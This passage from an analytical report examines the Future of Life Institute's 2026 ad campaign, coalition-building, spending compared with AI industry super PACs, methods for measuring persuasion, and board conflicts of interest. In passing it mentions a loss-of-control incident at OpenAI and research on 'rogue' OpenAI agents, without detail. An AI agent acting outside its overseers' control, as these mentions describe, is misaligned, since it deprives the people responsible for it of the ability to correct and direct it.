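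But the overlap is partial. A law on chatbots for children wouldn't stop anyone from building superintelligence, and a voter who agrees with "Wisdom" may have no objection to more powerful AI in laboratories or factories. FLI would be wrong to treat support for the slogan as support for a ban on superintelligence. Viewers also learn very little about what FLI wants, partly because of the lobbying rules.

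FLI's own polling suggests it didn't have to avoid the subject of control. *Americans Overwhelmingly Support Pro-Human Principles on AI* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) reports a survey of 1,004 likely voters, conducted on 19 and 20 February, who chose between pairs of opposing statements. The most popular principle was "Humanity must remain in control of AI", with 83 per cent, and one about protecting children from emotional manipulation came second, with 77 per cent. These figures are weak evidence of how strongly people feel, since hardly anyone would choose the opposite of either statement. FLI also ran the poll after launching the advertisements, so it can't have based them on these results.

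FLI wrote in its launch announcement that large majorities in all five states strongly supported regulating AI. If so, the campaign was less about changing people's minds than about making them care enough to complain. Aguirre told Cardinal & Pine that the public had to "demand change from the government".

### What FLI spent, and whether the campaign lasted

FLI doesn't appear to have published what Protect What's Human cost. It described the $8 million as a maximum, writing in February that the campaign "could spend up to" that amount and in March that it "will spend up to" it. Some news coverage omitted this qualification. Combs, for example, reported an "$8 million advertising blitz".

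North Carolina is the only state with a reported figure. FLI was spending $1.2 million there on television, streaming and online advertising, or about 11 cents per resident. If FLI spent $100,000, the smallest six-figure sum, in each of the other four states, the initial total would be $1.6 million. If it spent as much in each of them as in North Carolina, the most populous of the five, the initial total would be $6 million, and FLI would have had to add $2 million later to reach the ceiling.

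An outsider could narrow this range. US television and radio stations must keep public records of who bought advertisements about national political issues and how much they paid. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, publishes a library of political and social advertising with approximate spending. Streaming services have no similar duty, so a total drawn from these records would be a minimum.

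It also isn't clear how long the advertisements ran. In the Future of Life Institute's newsletter archive, the short summary of the March issue mentions "our new Protect What's Human campaign", but the summaries of the eight issues from April to November don't mention it. In early December, FLI's home page still listed the campaign among its recent projects. The slogan lasted through the November elections, but there is no good evidence that the television advertising did. FLI probably bought a burst of advertising early in the year and then put more of its effort into the coalition.

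FLI had some successes with state governments soon afterwards, though not obviously because of the advertising. On 9 March it announced that Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, had told state agencies to work with it on training crisis counsellors and on a form for reporting harm from AI. In June FLI used its newsletter to praise an Illinois law as the strongest AI safety bill in the country. Neither state was among the five where the campaign began.

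### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

While FLI was preparing the advertisements, it was also recruiting allies. The Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026), an extract from a report in The Verge, describes a meeting of about 90 political, religious and community leaders at a Marriott hotel in New Orleans. None of them knew who else FLI had invited until they walked in. They included conservative academics, union representatives, people who had drafted Bernie Sanders to run for president, and supporters of Donald Trump. The extract dates the meeting to early January, but *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* gives the dates as 26 to 28 January.

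The secrecy probably helped, because a union leader who had seen the guest list might have worried about appearing with Trump's allies, and they might have had the same worry about union leaders. Aguirre opened the meeting by telling the guests that 95 per cent of both Democrats and Republicans wanted AI regulated, according to a post on the G20 Interfaith Forum's blog that has the same title as his essay, *Keep The Future Human*.

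FLI published the resulting declaration on 4 March, a little over three weeks after the advertisements began, and promoted the advertising campaign in the same press release. The advertisements "Hands" and "Wisdom" make much the same argument as the declaration's preamble, which describes "a race to replace" people as creators, carers and companions and then in most jobs. But the declaration goes much further, because it includes the prohibition on superintelligence.

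The website of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* displays the logos of a wide coalition, including the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest US union federation; the conservative Institute for Family Studies; and Progressive Democrats of America. Groups that already campaigned on extreme AI risk, such as ControlAI and Pause AI, make up only a small part of the list. A church or union can also take the message to its own members, who may trust it more than an advertisement from an organisation they've never heard of.

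Much of the declaration's mass support may have come through Ekō, an experienced petition group. Ekō's *Stop the Race to Replace Humans* (2026) asks people to sign and says the declaration's creators wanted help making it "the largest public campaign on AI in history". Ekō's text is angrier than FLI's. It accuses billionaires of treating the world as a laboratory and barely describes the five groups of principles. Some of the million or so signers may therefore have signed more out of anger at Elon Musk and Sam Altman, whom Ekō names in its first sentence, than because they agreed with every demand.

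The Pro-Human AI Coalition is a separate organisation with more than 50 member groups on four continents. Its founders include Aguirre and Frank McCourt, the businessman behind Project Liberty, which wants people to control their own data online. The coalition plans to develop campaigns with "messaging proven to move people from concern to action". It also wants to help build AI systems that are safe, open and fair, a more constructive task than anything in "Hands" or "Wisdom".

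### The Pro-Human Assembly

On 15 September, seven weeks before the midterm elections, FLI held the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. Curi (2026), in *Coxon, Bernie and Bannon unite for "pro-human" AI*, lists speakers including Sanders, the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn, the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, the Catholic archbishop of San Francisco, the head of the National Association of Evangelicals, and Garcia. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left the AI company Anthropic over safety fears, also spoke. Several hundred people came, according to Stan (2026), in *Hit the brakes*.

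Sanders told them, "When you are racing towards a cliff, you hit the brakes." He asked Trump to negotiate a treaty with China's president, Xi Jinping, to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Bannon thought Congress would be too slow and wanted the president to act alone. He also wanted to cut China off from American computer chips.

These plans would be hard to carry out together, because China has little reason to sign a treaty with a country that is trying to cut off its supply of chips. The coalition's members agree that AI companies have too much freedom but disagree on how to restrain them. A general term like "pro-human" hides this disagreement, which helps attract supporters but will help much less when Congress has to choose between bills.

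The day after the Assembly, Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI. The Assembly may have encouraged her, but so may the heads of several leading AI companies, who had endorsed slowing down a few days earlier.

Holding the event so close to an election brought FLI nearer to candidate politics than the advertisements had. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers and one of the speakers, told Curi that she hoped Democrats would make safety a priority and "turn the tide" in the election. She was speaking for her union in an interview, and FLI isn't responsible for what she said. A charity can invite candidates for reasons other than their candidacy, such as their work on AI bills, if it makes sure that nobody uses the event to campaign. The presence of both Sanders and Blackburn also makes it hard to argue that FLI was helping one party.

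### Comparison with Leading the Future

FLI's campaign looks small next to the AI industry's political spending. The largest industry group is Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that started in August 2025 with money from OpenAI's president and some of the company's investors. A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited sums for or against candidates if it doesn't coordinate with them. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reported in June that Leading the Future had raised over $100 million and backed candidates in nearly 30 races. By August, the Arizona Capitol Times (2026) was calling it a $140 million network.

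A rival network, Public First, supports stricter rules and has received money from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, totalled the two networks' spending from federal election records. Tomorrow Together, a Democratic group that supports regulation, bought advertising against the Republican senators Jon Husted and Roger Marshall, according to Gold (2026), in *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans*.

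| Who | Amount | For what |
|---|---:|---|
| FLI | up to $8 million | Issue advertising, starting in five states |
| Leading the Future | $140 million | The whole network |
| Leading the Future and Public First | $50.7 million | Congressional primaries |
| The same two networks | $21.3 million | One of those primaries, in New York |
| Tomorrow Together | $2.5 million | Opposing two senators |

Leading the Future's network is more than 17 times the size of FLI's maximum budget for its whole campaign, which was about $8 million. The network spent about that much in the New York primary just on opposing Alex Bores, a state legislator who had written an AI safety law. Bores lost, and in September he spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly. FLI's case for political campaigning was that somebody had to counter the companies' spending. Buterin had rejected that case, but these figures give it some support.

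Comparing the totals is too simple, because the two sides were buying different things. FLI's advertisements discuss AI and name no candidates. Most of the industry's advertisements name candidates, and the Texas Tribune (2026) found that most AI super PAC advertisements didn't explicitly mention AI. One praises a candidate for supporting "American innovation", the police and a lower cost of living. Researchers who catalogued more than 175 such advertisements, in a project that opposes the industry's spending, came to a similar conclusion. A super PAC can influence votes on AI bills for years by helping a friendly candidate win, without changing voters' opinions about AI. Eight million dollars can decide a single low-turnout primary, but it is a small amount per person across five states.

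Build American AI, an offshoot of Leading the Future, is a closer counterpart to Protect What's Human. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported that Build American AI would spend millions of dollars on issue ads for federal rules in place of state ones. The two sides may have been much more evenly matched in their spending on issue ads.

The industry's money didn't work as its donors had hoped either. Sledge found that, as of late October, only 5 per cent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Campaign finance experts told him that the companies had underestimated public anger about data centres and jobs. After the vote, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* ran the headline "US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation". FLI had advertised about jobs, but neither "Hands"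 nor "Wisdom" seems to have featured data centres, which became one of the most heated issues of the year.

The industry's super PACs' spending is easier to check than FLI's. Super PACs have to report their donors and their spending on each race to the Federal Election Commission, which is how Sledge could report what they spent on a single primary. FLI's issue advertising names no candidates, so FLI doesn't have to file those reports. FLI's next tax return and audit will probably combine the cost of Protect What's Human with everything else it spent on marketing in 2026.

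## Measuring whether the films and campaigns worked

FLI has published large view counts for two of its films, but it doesn't appear to have published any test of whether a film or an advertisement changed what people think. Experiments by other researchers suggest that most political messages change opinions only slightly, and often not for long. A rough calculation suggests that FLI's advertising in North Carolina cost between $12.50 and $143 for each opinion it changed.

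A campaign can count four things:

- **Exposure** is how often a film or advertisement appeared in front of somebody.
- **Attention** is whether people watched it through, remembered it or passed it on.
- **Changed opinion** is the difference between what viewers think and what the same people would have thought without seeing it.
- **Changed policy** is a law or decision that would otherwise have gone another way.

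Broad political support for a bill doesn't guarantee that it becomes law. The Future of Life Institute's *2024 Annual Report* (2026) describes bipartisan support for SB 1047, an AI safety bill, as "unprecedented", but California's governor vetoed the bill in 2024.

### What FLI has counted

| | The three films | Protect What's Human |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | View counts for the two *Slaughterbots* films only | No figures |
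| Attention | Press coverage, but no watch time | No figures |
| Changed opinion | No figures | A national poll with no comparison group |
| Changed policy | A hope of influencing UN delegates | No specific claim |

FLI's view counts for the *Slaughterbots* films are slightly inconsistent. Future of Life Institute's *Slaughterbots Sequel Warns of Widespread Proliferation of Lethal AI Unless UN Acts* (2021), published when the sequel was released, put the original at "over 70 million views". Three weeks later, Jones's *December 2021 Newsletter* (2021) put the sequel at more than 10 million across YouTube, Facebook and Twitter. Together these come to more than 80 million, but Future of Life Institute's *Communications* page still gives "75+ million" for the two films.

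Most of the 70 million views were not on FLI's own YouTube channel, which had about 17 million views for all its videos in September 2025. Each site counts views differently. YouTube has generally counted a view after about 30 seconds, while Facebook counted one after three, so the total could include people who saw only a few seconds of a seven-minute film. FLI could show how much people watched by publishing the average watch time, which the sites give to whoever posts a video.

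Future of Life Institute's *2023 Annual Report* (2025) describes the film *Artificial Escalation* at some length but gives no view count for it. The report counts 1,300 articles that mentioned FLI in six months, 40,000 newsletter readers and more than 10,000 podcast listeners, but these figures are for FLI as a whole. FLI had published its letter calling for a pause in March 2023, so the letter probably accounts for much more of the press coverage than the film does.

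The Future of Life Institute's best evidence of changed policy comes from its lobbying, not its films. FLI says in its annual report for 2022 that it sent the European Commission recommendations on general-purpose AI in August 2021. Slovenia, which then held the EU presidency, proposed leaving such systems out of the AI Act, and France put requirements for them back in May 2022. FLI calls its role "instrumental". It may be right, but this is its own account, and many other groups were also lobbying on the law.

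Of the *Slaughterbots* sequel, Jones wrote only that its audience and press coverage put it in a good position to influence delegates at the UN review conference. The conference ended with just an agreement to keep talking.

### Does fiction about killer robots change minds?

Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts, tested whether science fiction films affect opinion on autonomous weapons. They surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans and describe the results on the website Good Authority. They asked half the sample first about the science fiction films they had seen and then about autonomous weapons. The other half got the questions in reverse order, so only the first half had film robots fresh in mind. They also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" changed people's answers. Neither the question order nor the name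 had a significant effect overall. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, especially if they had just been asked about films.

In earlier work on public support for a ban, Carpenter had similarly argued that campaigners were "channeling popular concern about autonomous systems, not manufacturing it".

The experiment is only weak evidence about *Slaughterbots*, because nobody in it watched a film. The sample was also too small to rule out a useful effect. With 500 people in each half, the margin of error on the difference between the halves is about 6 percentage points for a yes-or-no question, and a campaign that moved opinion by 3 points would have done very well.

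The arguments people hear do seem to affect their support for autonomous weapons. Duck of Minerva's *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), a reply to Carpenter, describes an experiment in which support rose when the researcher presented the weapons as more necessary. FLI's films present only the case against them, so viewers persuaded by a film could change their minds again after hearing the military case for the weapons.

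Calvert Jones and Celia Paris came closer to testing FLI's kind of film. In three experiments for *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018), they gave people extracts from dystopian stories such as *The Hunger Games*. Compared with people who saw nothing, those who got the extracts were about 8 percentage points more likely to accept that radical acts such as armed rebellion could be justified. The stories did not reduce their trust in government. So dystopian fiction can shift a political attitude, at least straight afterwards, though not always the one a critic would expect. But the experiments didn't test a film that ends with a scientist asking for a treaty, and experimenters can make participants pay attention, which FLI can't do with viewers on Facebook.

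### Trials of AI warnings and political advertisements

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people in total, showing them news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits. Headlines about catastrophic risks made people more worried about catastrophe but did not reduce their worry about present harms, which remained their main concern. In an earlier trial in the United States and the Netherlands, news items raised awareness of the risk that AI could wipe out humanity, and participants generally trusted mainstream media more than YouTube channels.

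These trials had a similar subject to FLI's warnings about superintelligence, but they used headlines, which are much shorter than films. They are less relevant to "Hands" and "Wisdom", which concern jobs and childhood. People can also become more worried without supporting a particular law.

The best evidence about advertising comes from elections. Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck (2020) tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential campaign in 59 experiments on 34,000 people. On average an advertisement moved a candidate's rating by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. It moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, too little to distinguish from zero. The effects didn't vary much with who paid for the advertisement, who saw it, or whether it was an attack.

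Minali Aggarwal and colleagues (2023) studied a campaign about the same size as FLI's. A group opposed to Donald Trump spent $8.9 million over eight months on online advertising to 2 million voters in five states. The advertising had no detectable effect on overall turnout, but it raised turnout by about 0.4 percentage points among people who leaned towards Joe Biden and lowered it by about 0.3 points among those who leaned towards Trump.

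FLI might do better than this, because most Americans had firm views about Trump, while many have thought little about AI law, and FLI isn't asking viewers to abandon their party. But an issue advertisement without a specific request also gives people less to be persuaded of.

### What a changed opinion might cost

North Carolina is the best place to try a calculation because the campaign's budget there is known. It was $1.2 million, according to Cardinal & Pine's *NC ad campaign calls for AI regulations to protect what's human* (2026). No view count has been published, so the calculation has to assume one from typical ad prices. It uses Coppock and colleagues' 0.7 points as the low effect and Jones and Paris's 8 points as the high effect.

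| Step | Figure | Basis |
|---|---:|---|
| Budget | $1,200,000 | Reported |
| Price of one full view of a 60-second advertisement | $0.125 | Assumed |
| Full views | 9,600,000 | Calculated |
| Views per person | 8 | Assumed |
| People reached | 1,200,000 | Calculated |
| Cost per person reached | $1 | Calculated |
| Share who change their minds, low | 0.7% | Measured for candidate advertisements |
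| Share who change their minds, high | 8% | Measured for dystopian stories |
| Opinions changed | 8,400 to 96,000 | Calculated |
| **Cost per changed opinion** | **$143 to $12.50** | Calculated |

The effect is the largest uncertainty and makes an elevenfold difference. If each person saw the advertisements four times instead of eight, FLI would have reached twice as many people, and both costs would halve provided four views worked as well as eight.

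The high effect is probably too high. If three-quarters of the people FLI reached already wanted AI regulated, as in its national poll the previous autumn, only 300,000 were left to persuade. To change 96,000 minds, the advertisements would have had to win over nearly a third of them. The low figure requires fewer than 3 per cent, which is much easier to believe. (The true effect could also be zero, in which case no price per changed opinion exists.)

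A changed opinion may not last either. Alan Gerber and colleagues (2011) found that television advertising for the governor of Texas strongly affected voters' preferences, but the effects soon disappeared. If FLI needs people to remember its message when a legislature votes months later, it may have to pay to reach them several times.

Even if *Slaughterbots* had cost half a million dollars, that would be less than a cent per claimed view, compared with 12.5 cents in the North Carolina example. But many of the film's views may have lasted only seconds, and FLI can't guarantee that another film will go viral. The sequel, made by the same production company on the same subject, had about a seventh as many views when FLI reported on it.

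### Estimates for AI safety videos

*Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"* (Abramovitch and Chen, 2025) is the main public attempt to compare the costs of AI safety videos. It starts with viewer-minutes, which are views multiplied by a video's length and by the share of it that people watch. It then multiplies these by three scores: how influential the audience is, how well the video conveys its message, and how far the rater agrees with that message. The last score can be negative, so a video can count against its maker if the rater thinks its message is wrong.

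They estimate that good channels produce 150 to 300 of these adjusted minutes per dollar. Paying YouTube to promote a video buys only about 8 unadjusted minutes per dollar, the rate assumed in the North Carolina example. They put a Super Bowl advertisement at $8 million for 30 seconds in front of 120 million people, which also works out to about 8 minutes per dollar. The assumed rate is therefore reasonable for mass advertising, though local television could cost more or less.

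A successful video can be much cheaper. A film by 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, has passed 10 million views. Abramovitch and Chen put its cost at $126,000 including staff time, or 1.3 cents per view before any later promotion. *Writing Doom*, which won FLI's 2024 contest, has had about 507,000 views. If the average viewer watched a third of its 27 minutes, that is 228 viewer-minutes for each dollar of the $20,000 prize. The prize may not have covered the cost of making the film, in which case the viewer-minutes per dollar of total cost would be lower.

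Abramovitch and Chen's figures are rough. Michaël Trazzi, who makes videos about AI, complained that they had rated his TikTok clips at 18 minutes per dollar when the correct figure was 389. He later calculated 160, using their figure for his costs and no quality scores. He also found that their entry for FLI's podcast mistakenly included all 17 million views on FLI's channel, when the podcast had only about 1 million. About 12 million came from three videos about slaughterbots and nuclear war, and the $500,000 they entered as the cost probably didn't include making those videos. Abramovitch replied that he had meant to count the whole channel and that FLI hadn't yet answered his request for data.

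*Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos* also objects that viewer-minutes are the wrong measure if the aim is to get people to act. This applies strongly to FLI, which wanted viewers to sign a petition in 2021 and to demand a change from the government in 2026. Signatures that came through a link in the film, or calls to legislators from areas where the advertisements ran, would be better measures.

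### Why polls can't show that FLI caused the support

Most Americans wanted AI slowed down or regulated well before FLI bought its advertisements. In *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, 49 per cent of respondents in 2023 thought AI development was too fast and 2.5 per cent thought it too slow. In a separate poll that year, 72 per cent preferred to slow it down. In FLI's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults four months before the campaign, three-quarters wanted strong regulation. Hardin claimed similar support in the five target states when the campaign began.

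*New Poll* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) reports a national poll taken ten days after the launch. It can't show the advertisements' effect, because FLI had asked different questions in the autumn. The five states where the advertisements were running also have only about 9 per cent of the US population, so roughly 90 of the 1,004 people in the sample would have lived there, far too few to compare with everybody else.

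Even with a series of identical polls, it would have been hard to separate the influence of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) from that of the news. FLI's monthly newsletters for 2026 cover a loss-of-control incident at OpenAI, a criminal investigation of an AI company in Florida, a papal encyclical on AI, and Meta's settlement of a child safety lawsuit. Any of these could have made people want stricter rules. The AI industry was also spending far more than FLI on political advertising, so public support could have held steady because the two campaigns offset each other.

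FLI may have had some influence through the news, since journalists quote its staff and it helped start the public argument about AI risk in 2023. But any such influence came from years of work by many people and can't be credited to one advertising campaign.

### A test that could settle it

FLI could have learned much more by starting its advertisements at different times in different places. Gerber and colleagues did this in 2006 with the Texas governor's campaign, which let them choose at random when advertising began in each media market (an area served by the same television stations) and how much of the roughly $2 million of advertising each market got. Pollsters interviewed about 1,000 voters a day. National news reached every market, so it couldn't explain why opinion moved first where the advertisements had started first.

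A version for Protect What's Human might work like this:

1. FLI picks 20 small media markets and sorts them into ten pairs with similar populations, voting records and views on AI.
2. A coin toss decides which market in each pair gets the advertisements first.
3. An outside pollster asks people in all 20 markets the same questions before the advertisements start, while they run and a month after they stop. The pollster doesn't mention FLI.
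4. FLI then advertises in the other ten markets, and the pollster checks whether opinion moves there too.

FLI would have to concentrate its money for a poll to detect an effect. In the North Carolina example it reached about one resident in nine, so even the high effect would move statewide opinion by less than 1 percentage point, which an ordinary poll would miss. At the same price of $1 per person, FLI could show the advertisements to nearly everybody in ten markets of 300,000 people each for about $3 million.

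To detect a change of 3 points, the pollster would need roughly 3,300 people in each group of markets, and somewhat more because neighbours tend to think alike. At an assumed $5 per interview, three rounds would cost about $100,000, little more than 1 per cent of the campaign's maximum budget. Detecting a change of 1 point would take nine times as many interviews. The questions should also cover how much people care about AI and whether they have contacted a legislator, since most people already agree that AI needs regulating.

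Testing the films would be even cheaper. A researcher could show *Artificial Escalation* to a random half of an online panel and an unrelated short film to the other half, then survey both groups about AI in nuclear command, once that day and again a month later.

Neither test would detect a film's effect on a handful of powerful people. FLI gave its 2023 Future of Life Award to the makers of *WarGames* and *The Day After*, two 1983 films about nuclear war that it credited with prompting "tangible, preventative action from leaders". Some evidence supports this. Ronald Reagan wrote in his diary that *The Day After* had left him "greatly depressed", and after he saw *WarGames* he asked his generals whether somebody could really break into military computers. The following year he signed a directive on computer security. If *Slaughterbots* had a similar effect on a minister or a diplomat, the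 evidence would be in diaries, meeting records and drafts of treaty text.

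## Judging independence when one group funds, produces and campaigns

FLI takes no money from AI companies, and its large reserve leaves it largely free from donor pressure and able to attack any company it likes. The reserve also allows FLI to become the main source of income for someone else's newsroom, so the people it pays to make media aren't always as independent as FLI is.

### Three kinds of independence

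People who call a media funder "independent" may mean any of these:

- Independence from donors: nobody who gives FLI money can change what it campaigns for.
- Independence from AI companies: FLI has no financial reason to go easy on a company or to help it against its rivals.
- Grantees' independence from FLI: the newsrooms, journalists and video creators it pays can publish what they like, including criticism of FLI.

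The reserve clearly helps FLI stand up to donors. It kept campaigning after Buterin objected in public, and it could afford to.

The reserve also helps FLI stay independent of AI companies, which may be harder for other groups. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated rogue OpenAI agents, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. The next large round of such funding depends on AI companies going public. A group hoping for some of it has a reason to want those share sales to go well.

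The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) came out on 18 November, about three weeks after Anthropic filed to go public. In it, Tegmark told potential investors to consider whether the return was "worth risking the lives of their loved ones". Aguirre called on Anthropic to stop pursuing recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, and to push for a law requiring its competitors to stop too.

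The share of a grantee's income that comes from FLI is probably a better guide to its independence than any written promise. FLI supplied all of Improve the News's income in 2022, and a newsroom with one funder has to worry about losing it even if that funder never asks for anything. Tarbell is much safer, because FLI's $150,000 was a small part of its budget and FLI is not its largest donor.

The reserve also removes a useful check, because a charity that has to raise money must explain itself to people who can refuse. An earlier version of the Future of Life Institute's (FLI's) finances page gives its 2024 income from individual and new donors as $85,000, about half of 1 per cent of what it spent. FLI's auditors noted that one donor accounted for 99 per cent of its 2025 revenue. That donor was Lightcone, whose directors overlap with FLI's own, so no outside funder can cut the budget after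 a bad campaign.

### What FLI's safeguards cover

FLI points to several safeguards. Buterin has no role in its decisions, an outside firm audits its accounts, and FLI refuses donations from AI companies and from any government.

The refusal covers companies but not people who have become rich from them, so an Anthropic founder could apparently give FLI money as a private individual, as Musk did in 2015. The audit is also limited, because the auditors looked at FLI's internal controls to plan their work but wrote that they were giving no opinion on how well those controls function.

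The main written safeguard is the Future of Life Institute's *Conflict of Interest Policy* (2024), which the board adopted on 24 February 2024. It forbids people to use their position to benefit themselves, their friends or relatives, or any "outside interests or personal agenda". The mere appearance of a competing interest counts as a potential conflict, and the board then has to follow these steps:

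1. The director concerned tells the board all the relevant facts.
2. The director gives a view on whether there is a conflict and leaves the meeting.
3. The other directors decide whether there is one.
4. If there is, the director can supply information but has to leave again before the final discussion and vote.
5. The others consider whether the deal is in FLI's interest, whether it is fair, and whether FLI could get a better one with reasonable effort.

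The secretary must record in the minutes who was present, what alternatives they discussed and how they voted. Directors and officers also sign a yearly statement listing any other organisations they are involved in that deal with FLI.

This procedure is sound, and stricter than a duty merely to declare an interest. It would have been useful for the three grants to Improve the News, but FLI made all of them before it adopted this version of the policy. As president of Improve the News, Tegmark had a duty to act in that charity's interest as well as FLI's, which the policy treats as a possible conflict. Under this version he would have had to leave the room, and presumably Chita-Tegmark would have too, so Aguirre, Krakovna and Tallinn would have made the decision.

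An exception could have let them stay. If FLI develops a project in partnership with another organisation where a director also holds a position, that "shall not by itself create a conflict of interest". The board still checks these partnerships for conflicts under the same policy, but it also takes guidance from a separate policy on cooperative projects, which FLI's finances page doesn't link to. FLI needs some exception of this kind, or most of its board would have to leave whenever it discussed Lightcone or the Future of Life Foundation, but the exception loosens the rule for the organisations that get the most money.

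The policy also protects only FLI. It does not cover whether a grantee can criticise FLI, refuse a suggested topic or publish a story FLI dislikes.

### Jaan Tallinn's place on the board

Tallinn is an FLI director and past donor who has also invested in AI companies. He was an early backer of DeepMind and sat on its board, according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the year he helped found FLI. NFX's *Investing Profile* lists him as an investor in Anthropic's funding rounds of May 2021 and April 2022.

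As recently as June 2026, FLI stated on its finances page that donors do not influence its positions "with the exception of Jaan Tallinn". By November it had replaced this with a statement that he has the same say as the other four directors and must follow the same conflict-of-interest rules. The new version describes his power more exactly, since he has one vote in five, but the old one acknowledged more openly that he was an exception. Neither version mentions his investments, which matter more than his past gifts.

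The policy might not keep Tallinn out of a decision about Anthropic. He would have to tell the board about a stake that might influence him, but the rule about leaving before the final vote refers to "the transaction", and FLI has no transactions with Anthropic. The FLI decisions that could affect the value of his shares are about what to campaign for. A general standard at the start of the policy covers "all transactions and decisions", so his colleagues could ask him to leave, though the policy doesn't clearly require them to.

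In practice, FLI doesn't act as if it is protecting Tallinn's investment in Anthropic. He hasn't publicly confirmed or denied in this context that he still has shares, but if he does, FLI tried to lower their value just before he could sell them on the open market. In April 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer asked him about his early investment and got no answer. FLI names Tegmark and Aguirre as signatories of the statement against Anthropic, but mentions no other director.

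The statement raises a different question about AI companies. Signatories on the website of *The MisAnthropic Statement* include Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of Musk's xAI who now runs another AI company, and Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, which distributes open models. Both may sincerely think Anthropic is reckless, but people in competing businesses also have something to gain if investors and politicians agree. FLI takes no money from them. A reader should still know that a condemnation of one AI company came partly from people at others. (The sentence that FLI quotes from the statement isn't in the text on the statement's website, so the organisers may have revised it.)

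Krakovna's job raises a similar but less discussed problem. She is a research scientist at DeepMind, so one of FLI's five directors works for a company whose donations FLI would refuse. Her expertise clearly benefits the board. But FLI refuses these companies' gifts because money can affect judgement, and a salary or shareholding can do that at least as much as a donation. FLI could easily address this by listing its directors' jobs and investments in AI companies next to its promise to refuse the companies' money.

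### What FLI pays its directors

In 2025, FLI paid one director $333,185 in consulting fees and spent $470,826 on payroll for a director. The accounts list both amounts as being for "various services" and don't name the recipients. The payroll figure is probably for Aguirre, who runs FLI full-time, and may include taxes and benefits as well as salary.

The payments totalled $804,011, about 4 per cent of FLI's spending excluding grants. The payroll portion was 9 per cent of its total staff costs. These are large sums for a charity that reported no pay for any director before 2021, but an organisation spending $46 million a year can reasonably pay its chief executive several hundred thousand dollars. The consulting fee is harder to judge without knowing what the director did for it.

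US law lets a charity pay its directors as long as the pay is reasonable for the work. If it overpays them, the IRS can impose penalty taxes on the recipients and sometimes on the directors who approved the pay. A charity gets some protection if people without a stake set the pay, compare it with similar jobs elsewhere and write down their reasons. FLI's policy requires all three steps. It bars anyone who gets a substantial part of their income from FLI, "directly or indirectly", from taking part in the decision.

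If two of the five directors depend on FLI for much of their income, only three can vote. If one of those two were Tegmark or Chita-Tegmark, the word "indirectly" would presumably exclude the other spouse as well, leaving two. All the directors have also worked together since 2014. Adding a couple of outside directors would make these votes much more convincing, and would also help with Improve the News and Lightcone.

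FLI's tax return for 2025 should name the directors who received the money. Schedule J of the return covers how the charity set its chief executive's pay, for example by using an outside consultant or a survey of pay for similar jobs.

### Four questions to ask about a film, article or advertisement

These rules concern FLI as a whole and don't help a viewer much in judging a particular video. It is more helpful to ask who paid for the video, who chose its message, who could have stopped it, and whether the audience could have known these things.

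| | Who paid? | Who chose the message? | Who could stop it? | Could the audience tell? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Artificial Escalation*, an FLI film | FLI | FLI and the producers | FLI | Yes, FLI released it under its own name |
| *Writing Doom*, a contest entry | FLI gave a $20,000 prize once the film existed | FLI set the question, Suzy Shepherd wrote the answer | Shepherd | FLI's results page names the winner |
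| A Verity article | Improve the News, mostly with money from FLI and Lightcone | Verity's editors | The editors and, in principle, Tegmark as president | Only by looking up the charity's funding |
| A video from the Digital Media Accelerator | FLI | The creator, within FLI's chosen topics | The creator | It depends on where the creator puts the notice |
| "Hands", a television advertisement | FLI | FLI | FLI | Yes, US broadcasters must identify the sponsor |

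FLI had the most control over *Artificial Escalation* and "Hands", but they are the easiest to judge because viewers know that a campaign group is making its case and can allow for that. The Verity article is harder to judge. FLI probably has no say in most of Verity's stories, but a reader who comes across one about AI policy is not told about Tegmark's two roles.

How independent a contest entry is depends heavily on the contest. Shepherd could choose her film's subject once she had accepted that superintelligence might be dangerous. Entrants in the 2025 contest had to convey the messages of Aguirre's essay, which is closer to writing an advertisement without a guarantee of payment.

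Connections between the people involved also matter when judging a contest's independence. SCAI's *Jaan TALLINN* lists Tallinn as a co-founder of the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, the FLI grantee whose researchers shared a second prize in the Worldbuilding Contest. The judges may have had good reasons for choosing the entry, which a rival finalist considered strong, but readers of the results would have benefited from knowing about the connection.

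Judging each item separately misses the effect that several can have together. Someone could see "Hands" on television, watch a sponsored video that evening and read a Verity story the next morning, and take them for three independent sources. People can recognize the connection only if each item clearly names FLI.

### How nonprofit newsrooms handle donors

Journalists have long dealt with this problem. The Institute for Nonprofit News, an association of several hundred newsrooms, requires its members to keep full authority over what they publish and to maintain a firewall between coverage and income. Members must also publish the name of every donor who gives $5,000 or more in a year. The Society of Professional Journalists tells reporters to avoid conflicts of interest and disclose any they can't avoid.

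Tarbell comes close to these standards, with its public list of funders and its firewall. The weak point was NBC's late disclosure.

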